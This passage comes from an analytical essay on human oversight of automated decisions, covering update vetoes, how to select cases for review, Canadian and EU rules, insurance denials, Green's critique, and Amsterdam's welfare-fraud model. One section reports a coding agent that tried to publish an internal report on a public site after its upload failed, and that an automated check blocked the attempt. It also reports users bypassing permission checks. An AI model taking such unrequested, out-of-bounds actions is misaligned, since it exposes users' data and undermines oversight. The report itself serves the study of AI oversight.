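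These plans give hospitals less control over updates than the word "control" suggests. FDA's questions about opt-outs and rollback appear in non-binding guidance and do not give hospitals the right to refuse a version. The tests also mostly measure the software's own performance, so a new version could pass them even if its errors now occur where radiologists don't look.

Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. Once the high-risk duties apply, a substantially modified system will need a new assessment. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, so an employer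 that adapted a high-risk hiring tool could become legally responsible for much more than how it uses the tool.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that manufacturers of medical AI in the EU often keep their models unchanged to avoid the cost of a new assessment. The AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider set out in advance, but providers often can't foresee what an innovative system will need.

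The concept also seems to miss the kind of update in the invented example. The new version has the same purpose and fewer errors, so a provider could reasonably argue that it complies as well as before and needs no new assessment. But the number of wrong decisions would more than double because of the change in what reviewers know. Deployers will have to check for such changes themselves.

### Hard cases for the veto

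If attackers have found a way into a benefits system, delaying the security fix for a two-week trial could expose every claimant's records. The deployer should install the fix at once, test its effect on recommendations within a few days, and be ready to switch the system off if something goes wrong. This works best if the provider releases security fixes separately from changes to the model, so that the deployer doesn't have to accept a new model to get the fix. Even an urgent fix can usually go to a few machines first, as CrowdStrike's file should have.

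A frozen system can become less accurate or out of step with the law as conditions change. A credit model trained before a recession may misjudge applicants during one, and a frozen benefits system will keep applying a rule after parliament has repealed it. In medical AI, a decline in accuracy can go unnoticed. Manufacturers generally lock these systems after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, and the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy because that is not a reportable event. A freeze should therefore expire after, say, 90 days unless a named person renews it on fresh evidence that the system still works. Nobody should be able to veto a change that the law requires, though they may insist on testing whether the new version applies the law correctly.

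When a provider switches off the old version of a hosted model, the deployer can only adopt the new version, change supplier or do the work manually. A long notice period lets staff test the replacement while the old version still runs. For conventional software, the two sides can arrange for a third party to keep a copy in case the provider withdraws it, but few providers of leading language models would agree to that. The deployer can also no longer rerun old cases, so it needs complete logs in case someone appeals later.

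A power to veto updates can keep a biased system in use. DWP decided to retrain its Universal Credit model after finding that it flagged older claimants too readily. Suppose a fraud manager then vetoed the retrained version because it flagged fewer people. She could say, perhaps truthfully, that staff knew the old model and needed time to adjust. The EU AI Act could also give deployers a motive to block updates. Its high-risk duties generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline.

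A veto should require written reasons and the same comparison by group as an approval, and it should lapse unless someone outside the manager's chain of command confirms it. Affected communities may also claim a say in whether an update goes ahead. If the old version discriminates unlawfully and its replacement isn't ready, the deployer should stop the system and have staff decide the cases without it, rather than keep the old version running by default while the argument continues.

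## Choosing which decisions a person must review

Reviewers' time limits how many recommendations they can check properly. Suppose a system makes 600 recommendations a day and three reviewers have six hours each to check them. They have 1,080 minutes in total, or 1.8 minutes per recommendation. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can review 90 recommendations a day, or 15% of the total.

If a person must check all 600 cases and the office is 102 hours short, it can hire 17 more reviewers, let cases pile up, or have people sign for files they have barely opened. The last option is the cheapest and the hardest for outsiders to detect, so requiring human review of every case may in practice lead to symbolic approval.

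Cutting the number of reviews is not enough, though. Suppose 4% of the recommendations are wrong, or 24 a day. Assume that reviewers who spend 12 minutes on a review catch 60% of the errors they see, and that hurried reviewers catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Assume also that both groups wrongly change 2% of the correct recommendations they see.

| How reviewers spend the day | Errors they see | Errors they correct | Correct recommendations they wrongly change |
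|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 cases, 1.8 minutes each | 24 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| 90 cases picked at random, 12 minutes each | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 90 well-chosen cases (15% wrong), 12 minutes each | 13.5 | 8.1 | 1.5 |

Most of the gain from carefully reviewing only 90 files comes from choosing the right 90. Careful review of a random 90 corrects fewer errors than hurried review of every file. Its overall result is better only because the reviewer changes fewer correct decisions to wrong ones. Even that advantage is uncertain, since someone who clicks through every file may hardly change any decisions, right or wrong.

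### What makes a case worth reviewing

The more harm a wrong decision would do, the stronger the case for having a person review it. Reversibility matters almost as much, but it is easy to overestimate how reversible a decision is. A benefits office can pay withheld money later, with interest, but it can't undo the eviction of a claimant who missed the rent as a result.

Ambiguity and the need for individual judgement are different, although they often occur together. If two payslips show different wages for a claimant, the case is ambiguous, but a call to the employer will settle it. If a claimant missed an appointment because she was looking after a sick neighbour, the facts may be clear, but someone still has to decide whether that was a good reason.

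The case for reviewing a decision before it takes effect is weaker when the person affected can appeal quickly and effectively. But many people never appeal. In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Appeals also miss some errors, because a claimant rarely challenges an overpayment and a child can't challenge the hotline's mistaken dismissal of an abuse report.

These criteria can miss small errors that affect many people. If a system underpays 100,000 claimants by £20 each, no single case justifies 12 minutes of a reviewer's time, but the claimants lose £2 million in total. Someone who monitors the totals is more likely to find the error than someone who reads individual files.

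### The value of one review

The criteria can go into a rough calculation of what a review is worth:

V = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M − c

Here *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the catch rate, and *L* is the loss if a wrong recommendation takes effect. The false override rate is *f*, *M* is the loss when a reviewer replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of the review. Severe and irreversible harms raise *L*, a good appeal process lowers it, and ambiguity usually raises *p*.

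In an illustrative case, *p* = 0.04, *L* = £5,000, *f* = 0.02, *M* = £2,000 and *c* = £20. With a catch rate of 60%, the review prevents an expected loss of £120, causes an expected loss of £38.40 and costs £20, so V = £61.60. With a catch rate of 13.6%, it prevents an expected loss of only £27.20, so V = −£31.20. The break-even catch rate is 29.2%. A different *L* could easily reverse the result.

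If V is negative, the office can either drop the review or improve it. In this example, raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 60% is worth £92.80 per case, so the office would gain by spending anything less than that per case on the extra time or better evidence needed. When time is scarce, the office should compare value per minute. A review worth £100 that takes 10 minutes is a better use of time than one worth £150 that takes 30 minutes.

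The formula has two serious limits. First, its result depends on whose losses are counted in *L*. An employer is likely to put a low figure on the harm to an applicant it never meets, which is one reason to give affected people a say in the criteria. Second, the formula treats review only as a way to prevent loss. A defendant whose guilt looks certain still gets a trial, even though acquittal is unlikely. If the law or basic fairness entitles someone to a human decision, they should get one whatever the value of *V*.

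### Rules for picking cases

The simplest rule requires a person to review every decision in a chosen category, such as decisions to stop a disability benefit. People can know in advance whether someone must review their case, and an auditor can easily check that someone did. But reviewers get many obvious cases from the chosen category and no doubtful ones from outside it.

A confidence threshold sends reviewers the cases in which the system's confidence is lowest. This works if the system is well calibrated, meaning that recommendations it rates 90% likely to be right are right nine times in ten. It fails when a wrong answer carries no sign of uncertainty. For example, dividing a year's wages by 26 to estimate fortnightly income gives an exact figure even if the person's earnings varied, and a credit model that has merged the records of two people with the same name may still assign high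 confidence to its result.

Low confidence also doesn't mean that a reviewer would do better. Suppose a system is right about 70% of claims involving foreign income and reviewers are right about 60%. On claims from carers, the system is right 90% of the time and reviewers 97%. A confidence threshold of 80% would send reviewers the foreign-income claims, where they would make more errors than the system, but not the carers' claims, where they would make fewer.

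Learned deferral is meant to fix this. A second model estimates whether a reviewer or the first model is more likely to be right about each case, and sends the case to a reviewer only if the expected improvement justifies the review. In the example, it would send the carers' claims to reviewers and leave the others alone. The second model needs a record of how reviewers performed on cases with known answers. If it is trained on their past decisions instead, it will score prejudiced decisions as correct. Its estimates also go out of date when the reviewers' workload changes, and somebody has to oversee this model too.

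Random sampling catches few errors per hour of review, but it can reveal errors that the other selection rules miss. An office that reviews only low-confidence cases will never find out how often its system's high-confidence recommendations are wrong. Suppose the office uses 15 of its 90 daily reviews for a random sample of the cases that no other rule picked. If 2% of the recommendations in that group are wrong, the 300 cases sampled over 20 working days should contain about six errors. That is enough to show that the other rules miss some errors, and perhaps what the missed cases have in common.

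Another option is to have a person review only adverse outcomes, so that software can grant a claim but only a person can refuse one. This puts the effort where individuals most need protection. However, it saves little time in hiring, where most outcomes are rejections, and it does not catch mistaken approvals. Sometimes it is also unclear which outcome is adverse, as when investigating a report of child abuse could harm an innocent family but dismissing it could harm the child.

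For most offices, it makes sense to combine category rules for the most serious decisions, a threshold or deferral model for the rest, and a random sample to check both.

### Plans and permission requests

The timing of review also matters. Users of Anthropic's programming agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests, probably in part because they see a plan before the work starts, while they can receive hundreds of permission requests a day.

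Many users find ways to see fewer approval requests. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. If a deployer asks for too many approvals, users may therefore skip the important ones along with the trivial ones.

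The automated check that Anthropic made the default helps select which of an agent's actions a person reviews. It screens each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

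Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The check may not explain the whole gap, because an AI model graded the harm and people who keep manual approval may be doing different work.

A benefits office could divide the work in a similar way. A caseworker would settle with the claimant which income counts and for which period, and software would do the sums and flag odd results. In Robodebt, a single decision about the method by someone who understood the law could have prevented more harm than checking the arithmetic in a large number of cases.

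### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government sets the amount of human involvement according to the kind of system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels.

| Level | Likely impact | How long it lasts | Human role | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None required | No special approval |
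| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | None required | No special approval |
| III | High | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

At the two highest levels, the process must also include specific points where a person can intervene before the final decision. The department determines the level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire that covers effects on rights, health and economic interests, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

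The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision with a system's help, so a department can't avoid it just by having an officer sign off. This is a clear improvement on Article 22 of the GDPR, which doesn't apply when a person plays a real part in the decision.

The directive is weaker on individual cases because it assigns one level to the whole system. A Level II system might make thousands of trivial decisions and one that causes somebody to lose their home. The official responsible for the programme is also responsible for the assessment, and a lower score means less work, although the department must publish the result before the system goes live. At Levels III and IV, the directive requires staff training but sets no minimum time per case, so three reviewers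 could still make 600 "final decisions" a day at 1.8 minutes per file.

### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act goes further for one narrow category, remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule is one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems that start in December 2027.

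A system's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to which outputs need review, as face matching shows. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people and wrongly match one in 10,000, which makes ten false alerts. Two people on the watchlist also walk past, and the system spots both. It has handled 99.99% of faces correctly, yet ten of its 12 alerts are wrong, and each of those ten could lead to a wrongful arrest. Because *p* and *L* are both so high, it is easy to justify two reviewers per alert.

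If each reviewer catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 16% (40% of 40%). Their mistakes are probably related, since both are looking at the same blurred image, so the real figure is probably lower. "Separately" should mean that neither sees the other's answer before giving their own, which avoids the weakness of Uber's two sign-offs. A second reviewer also doubles the work and, if each wrongly rejects 2% of true matches, raises the share they reject together to about 4%.

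The article has a large exception. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate there. A false match in these settings can lead to someone losing their liberty.

### Clinicians and insurance denials

US health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reports a survey finding that 84% of insurers use AI or machine learning, most of them for decisions of this kind. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets software help with the process but allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports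 that legislatures in other states are also regulating AI in coverage decisions.

California's law sensibly covers denials, because they do the most harm, they depend on medical judgement, and a seriously ill patient may not have time to appeal. But a requirement that a doctor decide is easy to meet without anyone reading the file, as the Cigna case suggests. Doctors there signed denials that reportedly took 1.2 seconds each.

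A bill in Congress, the Doctors Not AI Act, tries to close that gap. *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* (Skeete, 2026) summarises the bill as requiring a licensed professional to evaluate the patient independently and not presume that the AI's output is valid. Denial notices would have to disclose the AI's role and the reviewer's credentials. A reviewer could not honestly comply in 1.2 seconds, but a patient would still have to find out how long the review took.

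A federal law could also protect patients whom state laws don't, because ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, overrides much state regulation. Monahan points out that ERISA itself gives patients very limited remedies.

### The applicants nobody reads

Reviewers who lack time will choose for themselves which cases to review. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found this when it examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that most employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions, although they thought the tools only supported their decisions because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. Managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants, and either rubber-stamped the rejections or did not intervene at all.

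In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them. It argues that human involvement has to cover every candidate, and that the people who helped design the scoring don't count as human involvement because they did their work long before anyone applied.

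The ICO does not report how many employers or applicants this affected, but it cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. This suggests the practice is common.

The manager's choice makes sense for her employer. If 50 good people apply for one job, the company loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting ten of them, so its *L* for a mistaken rejection is close to zero. But the applicants bear the loss, and by their reckoning she should spend her time on the people the tool rejected rather than those it has already favoured.

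The ICO says employers can lawfully either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision on every candidate or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. Reading 400 applications for 12 minutes each would take 80 hours. If the employer openly automates 380 rejections and one in ten of those applicants asks for human review, the extra work is 7.6 hours. That is manageable, and more honest than glancing at each application and calling it human review, but the safeguard depends on applicants suspecting a mistake in a rejection they may have half expected. An employer that takes this option should also read a random sample of the rejected applications properly.

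### When the system is better than the reviewer

Careful selection relies on reviewers being able to improve on the system in difficult cases, which is now doubtful in some fields. Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, starts with limited patient information, chooses questions and tests, and revises its diagnosis as results come in. In a study that the journal *Science* published on 22 October 2026, it diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

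Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that physicians in an earlier version of this comparison couldn't consult textbooks or colleagues, as they normally would. In the new comparison, access to textbooks raised the doctors' score by 14 points but still left them 47 behind. The study didn't test the effect of consulting colleagues, because it compared the system with individual physicians and not with specialist teams. The cases were also simulations, so the results don't show how patients would have fared. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes another study, which included actual cases from a Boston emergency department and found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors.

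If a system is right 83% of the time and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is nearly five times as likely to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one as to replace a right one with a wrong one. A generalist who solves 36% of such cases alone is unlikely to manage this by substituting their own opinion. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI that outperformed them did much worse than the AI alone.

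The *Science* study did not test doctors as reviewers, though, and checking can be easier than diagnosing. A doctor who could not have solved the case may still notice that the system has diagnosed appendicitis in someone whose appendix was removed years ago. The system was also wrong in 17% of the hard cases, so reviewers would still have many errors to catch. As systems improve, it makes sense to change what people review. A doctor can confirm that the test results belong to this patient. A diagnostic score can't determine the choice of treatment, which depends partly on how much risk and discomfort the patient will accept. Specialists can examine a sample of difficult diagnoses together, with more time than they would have on a busy ward.

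"Better" is also harder to define outside diagnosis. A later test can often confirm which disease a patient had, but whether caring for a neighbour was a good reason to miss an appointment cannot be tested. Saying that a system outperformed the caseworker on that question would only mean that it agreed more often with some other person's judgement.

### The case against a general right to a human decision

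The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people should not have a general right to have a human decide their case. He considers several possible grounds, including accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, and the wish for individual treatment, and finds that none justifies such a broad right. Human officials also make mistakes and often can't give a reliable account of their own reasons. Huq instead favors a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

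This is persuasive for many decisions. A driver caught by a speed camera gains nothing if an officer copies out the reading, but would gain a lot from proof that the camera was accurate. It is less persuasive where there is no outcome to calibrate against, as when an official must decide whether a parent's care is good enough. Green (2022) makes a similar distinction in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, granting that a general right may be unwise but citing work by Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

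More broadly, Green argues that governments use human review to justify systems they could not otherwise defend. In a survey of 41 policies on government algorithms, Green found 20 that prohibit or restrict only "solely" automated decisions, and argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do the checking such policies expect of them. Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it adopts the system. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision, Green thinks the government should not use it even with a reviewer, so no method of choosing cases for review would be adequate.

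## Review by affected communities and the public

A caseworker who clears a wrongly flagged claimant has corrected one decision. She has not settled whether the office should be hunting for fraud this way, and nobody asked her. Several questions about a decision-support system can't be answered from any single file:

- whether to use a system for this decision at all;
- what it should aim at, such as catching fraud or finding people who miss out on benefits;
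- which errors are worse, and for whom;
- where the threshold for a flag should lie;
- when to retire the system.

Experts can estimate how many more honest people a lower threshold for flagging fraud would delay, but they can't calculate how many delays are worth one prevented fraud, because that depends on values and on who has to wait. Such questions belong in community review, in which the people a system affects, or their representatives, examine the system or its rules and have a defined say in the result.

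### Green's argument, premise by premise

Green's case for moving decisions of this kind out of the reviewer's hands has four steps:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make their algorithms safe.
2. People can't reliably provide that oversight.
3. Requiring it anyway makes faulty systems look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff.
4. Agencies should therefore have to justify a system in writing, and the public should have to approve it, before anyone uses it.

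Green's survey of 41 policy documents supports the first step. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely. Ten of the 14 that stress discretion concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare that had drawn heavy criticism. Allegheny County, for example, answered its critics that supervisors had full discretion over the calls. Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, so the survey is a better guide to the range of approaches than to how common each one is.

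Green supports the second step partly with experiments like those on automation bias and partly with evidence from courts and police forces. American judges often override a risk score that recommends release and detain the defendant, so they are evidently willing to disagree with the software. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

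The argument needs only the claim that nobody should assume a particular form of oversight works until someone has tested it. The experiments' mixed results support that claim well. The second premise would be too strong if it meant that people can never oversee an algorithm, because Allegheny's call screeners resisted many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges.

Green's best example for the third step is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless unless judges are allowed to let it change a sentence, in which case every worry about its accuracy returns. In Detroit, after officers arrested a man on a false facial recognition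 match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

These cases show officials using human oversight to defend a system, but they don't show that the officials would have given the system up without that defence. Green also argues that if people object to a system's purpose, such as tracking everyone who walks through a square, accurate reviewers make the problem worse because they make the system harder to oppose.

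Under the proposed two-stage remedy, an agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the software is. It would then assess how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most low-discretion decisions, and people would make high-discretion decisions alone if the only available algorithm was untrustworthy. In other cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless research showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would do that research before launching the system, preferably testing it with laypeople first and then with the staff who would use it.

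The second stage is public approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires a department that wants a surveillance technology to publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the city council discusses at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

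### Replies to Green

One reply, from democratic theory, is to keep human oversight but distrust the overseers. Democracies hold regular elections and divide powers because officials may be incompetent or self-interested. An oversight system could guard against the same faults by rotating outside auditors so that they don't grow close to a client, having several people make the important decisions, letting one body check another, giving people a right of appeal, and publishing how well the overseers perform. Some of these measures conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years has less time to learn how a system fails.

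This approach keeps much of Green's proposal, including the written justification, but reveals a problem with requiring evidence. An agency can count injuries, but to test whether reviewers make decisions fairer, it must first decide what counts as fair, and people disagree about that.

Delay is the most serious practical objection. The risk assessments in Grimon and Mills's trial kept some children out of hospital. If a county that would get similar results first spent a year on reports and hearings, some children would be hurt unnecessarily. Existing manual processes rarely have to pass any test. But the evidence that the tool helps comes from that trial, and most proposed systems have no such evidence. A sensible compromise is for the public body to approve a limited trial quickly and decide on full use after seeing the results.

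Public approval can also become symbolic. Councillors who get a 90-page report two days before a vote, like a reviewer with 400 files, have too little time to examine what they are approving. If the system is bad, their approval gives it more legitimacy than a caseworker's signature could.

### Arnstein's ladder

Inviting people to comment is very different from letting them refuse. The standard way to grade the difference is the eight-rung ladder that Arnstein drew up for American city programmes (*A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, 1969). The table adds an example of each rung for a benefits system.

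| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Nonparticipation | The office puts claimants on a panel so that it can advertise their support |
| Therapy | Nonparticipation | The office runs sessions to cure claimants of their distrust |
| Informing | Tokenism | The office publishes a description of the system |
| Consultation | Tokenism | The office invites comments, then decides |
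| Placation | Tokenism | Claimants sit on a committee whose advice the office can ignore |
| Partnership | Citizen power | Claimants and the office negotiate the rules, and neither can change them alone |
| Delegated power | Citizen power | A claimants' body decides some matters itself, such as the threshold |
| Citizen control | Citizen power | A claimants' organisation runs the system |

Arnstein still counts placation as tokenism because those in power keep "the continued right to decide". She argues that participation without a redistribution of power lets them claim that they considered every side, even though only some sides benefit.

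Consent and veto both belong in the top three rungs, but they have different effects when a community body is slow or short of money. If the body doesn't respond, the system stays switched off when the office needs its consent, but can go ahead when the body only has a veto.

Green's two models give the public different degrees of influence. The Cambridge ordinance gives real power to elected councillors, though not specifically to the people under surveillance. Under the procedure for federal regulations, the agency consults the public, and courts can check whether it took the comments seriously.

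The ladder measures how much power participants have, but not how much they know. A claimants' panel that can veto a system after seeing only a slide presentation has too little information to use that power well, like the loan officer who can override a score of 31 but can't see the application.

### Four bodies and what they could stop

German works councils, which employees elect, come closest to partnership. By law, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. A works council can go to court to stop an employer that goes ahead alone. Since 2021, the law has treated an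 outside expert as necessary, at the employer's expense, when a works council has to assess an AI system.

Works councils' rights have limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, because the staff used private accounts that the employer couldn't see into and so was not monitoring. Works councils must also approve an employer's guidelines for choosing whom to hire, but they represent current employees, and rejected applicants have no vote. Reviewers may benefit more directly, because a works council can negotiate over monitoring such as a log of which pages each reviewer opened and for how long.

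Oakland, California, set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 after a dispute over a city surveillance centre. Since 2018, a department that wants surveillance technology has had to give the commission an impact report and a draft use policy. The commission advises the elected city council, which makes the decision. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council without one. The council banned city use of facial recognition in 2019, with the commission's support, and extended the ban to predictive policing in 2021. Departments must also report each year on the technology they use, which gives the council a regular chance to end its use.

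The ethics committee for West Midlands Police, in England, has advised on the force's data projects since 2019. Its members are mostly independent specialists and it publishes its papers, but the chief constable makes the final decision. In 2020 the committee considered a model meant to predict who would commit gun or knife violence. The developers had found a coding error that made the model look far more accurate than it was, and the committee unanimously rejected further work on it in that form. The police never put the model into use.

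In 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered two statisticians for Ofqual's advisory group on its exam-grading algorithm. They declined to join because, by the society's account, a confidentiality agreement would have kept them from discussing the chosen model publicly for years. Ofqual also ran a public consultation that drew more than 12,000 responses, but it covered principles, before anyone could see how the model would affect actual grades. Four days after students received their A-level results, and after street protests, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' grades.

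| Body | What it could see | What it could stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| German works councils | The employer's plans, with a paid expert for AI | Monitoring technology, until agreement or a binding ruling | Real bargaining power, but none over ChatGPT in private accounts |
| Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission | Impact reports, draft policies and yearly reports | Nothing alone | The city council banned facial recognition and predictive policing |
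| West Midlands ethics committee | Project proposals and test results | Nothing alone | The police dropped a faulty violence model |
| Ofqual advisory group | Technical plans, in confidence | Nothing | Students received the grades, then protests reversed them |

Three of the four bodies could only advise, yet two of those three got results. They worked in public, so an official would have had to ignore them openly. But publicity is a weak substitute for a veto. The West Midlands committee rejected a model that its own developers had found faulty, and it might have had less success against one that worked as the police wanted.

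### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted the people its system would affect and recorded what happened when it overruled them. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An investigator can demand bank records and visit an applicant's home unannounced. The city hoped to reduce the number of investigations, increase the share that were justified, and save €2.4 million a year.

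*Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes one employee who would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second who would investigate it and a third who would decide. The entry calls this "meaningful human intervention", but none of the three could have changed what the model looked for or whether the city used it.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, advised the city on welfare. City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised them to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research site hosted by the city, the council objected that treating year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and that it was using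 algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

The city followed the advice about the model's variables, removing age and several others, but rejected the advice to stop the project. This is placation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. Nobody asked the elected city councillors to vote on it, and they heard about it only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the trial.

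### Which applicants should bear the errors

Amsterdam tested the first version of its welfare fraud algorithm on past applications, without consequences for the applicants. The figures for that version in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show why "unbiased" needs a definition.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
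| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, because its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations.

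That choice leaves other gaps open. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, against 40% of the non-Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the rate among people with nothing to investigate would have been

Dutch: 13.7 ÷ 53.0 = 26%

non-Dutch: 13.7 ÷ 40.3 = 34%

An honest non-Dutch applicant would still have faced the greater risk. When groups differ in the share of cases that deserve investigation, no adjustment can equalise all these measures unless the model is perfect. That difference may itself be partly an error, because the city's investigators decided which cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that their labels were subjective. A statistician can set out the options, but choosing one means deciding who may be treated unjustly.

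The city adjusted the weight that training gave to past cases, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared in tests. But the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for, grew.

### The trial and the decision to stop

The model assessed about 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The biases returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than those of caseworkers.

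The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable. According to it, the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because Lighthouse had detailed results that the city calculated at its request. But the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, so neither account can compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold, a score of 0.56, was too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation and far fewer real applications did. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it would not have explained why the biases had reversed.

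The project team wanted another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the trial because the city could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had urged the city to do so that month. The elected council agreed with the decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

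The Participation Council had predicted the discrimination problem 20 months earlier but did not stop the project. A veto in March 2022 would have saved most of the money and spared the applicants in the trial. But it would also have prevented the city from learning that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people, which it discovered by testing them while building the model. When the trial ended, those caseworkers resumed the screening. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters that stopping was "a bit like no decision", because the manual process was biased too.

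This is the most concrete harm from delay, though the trial gave little reason to think the model would have been better. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. A body that can reject a system should therefore also be able to demand an examination of whatever replaces it. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

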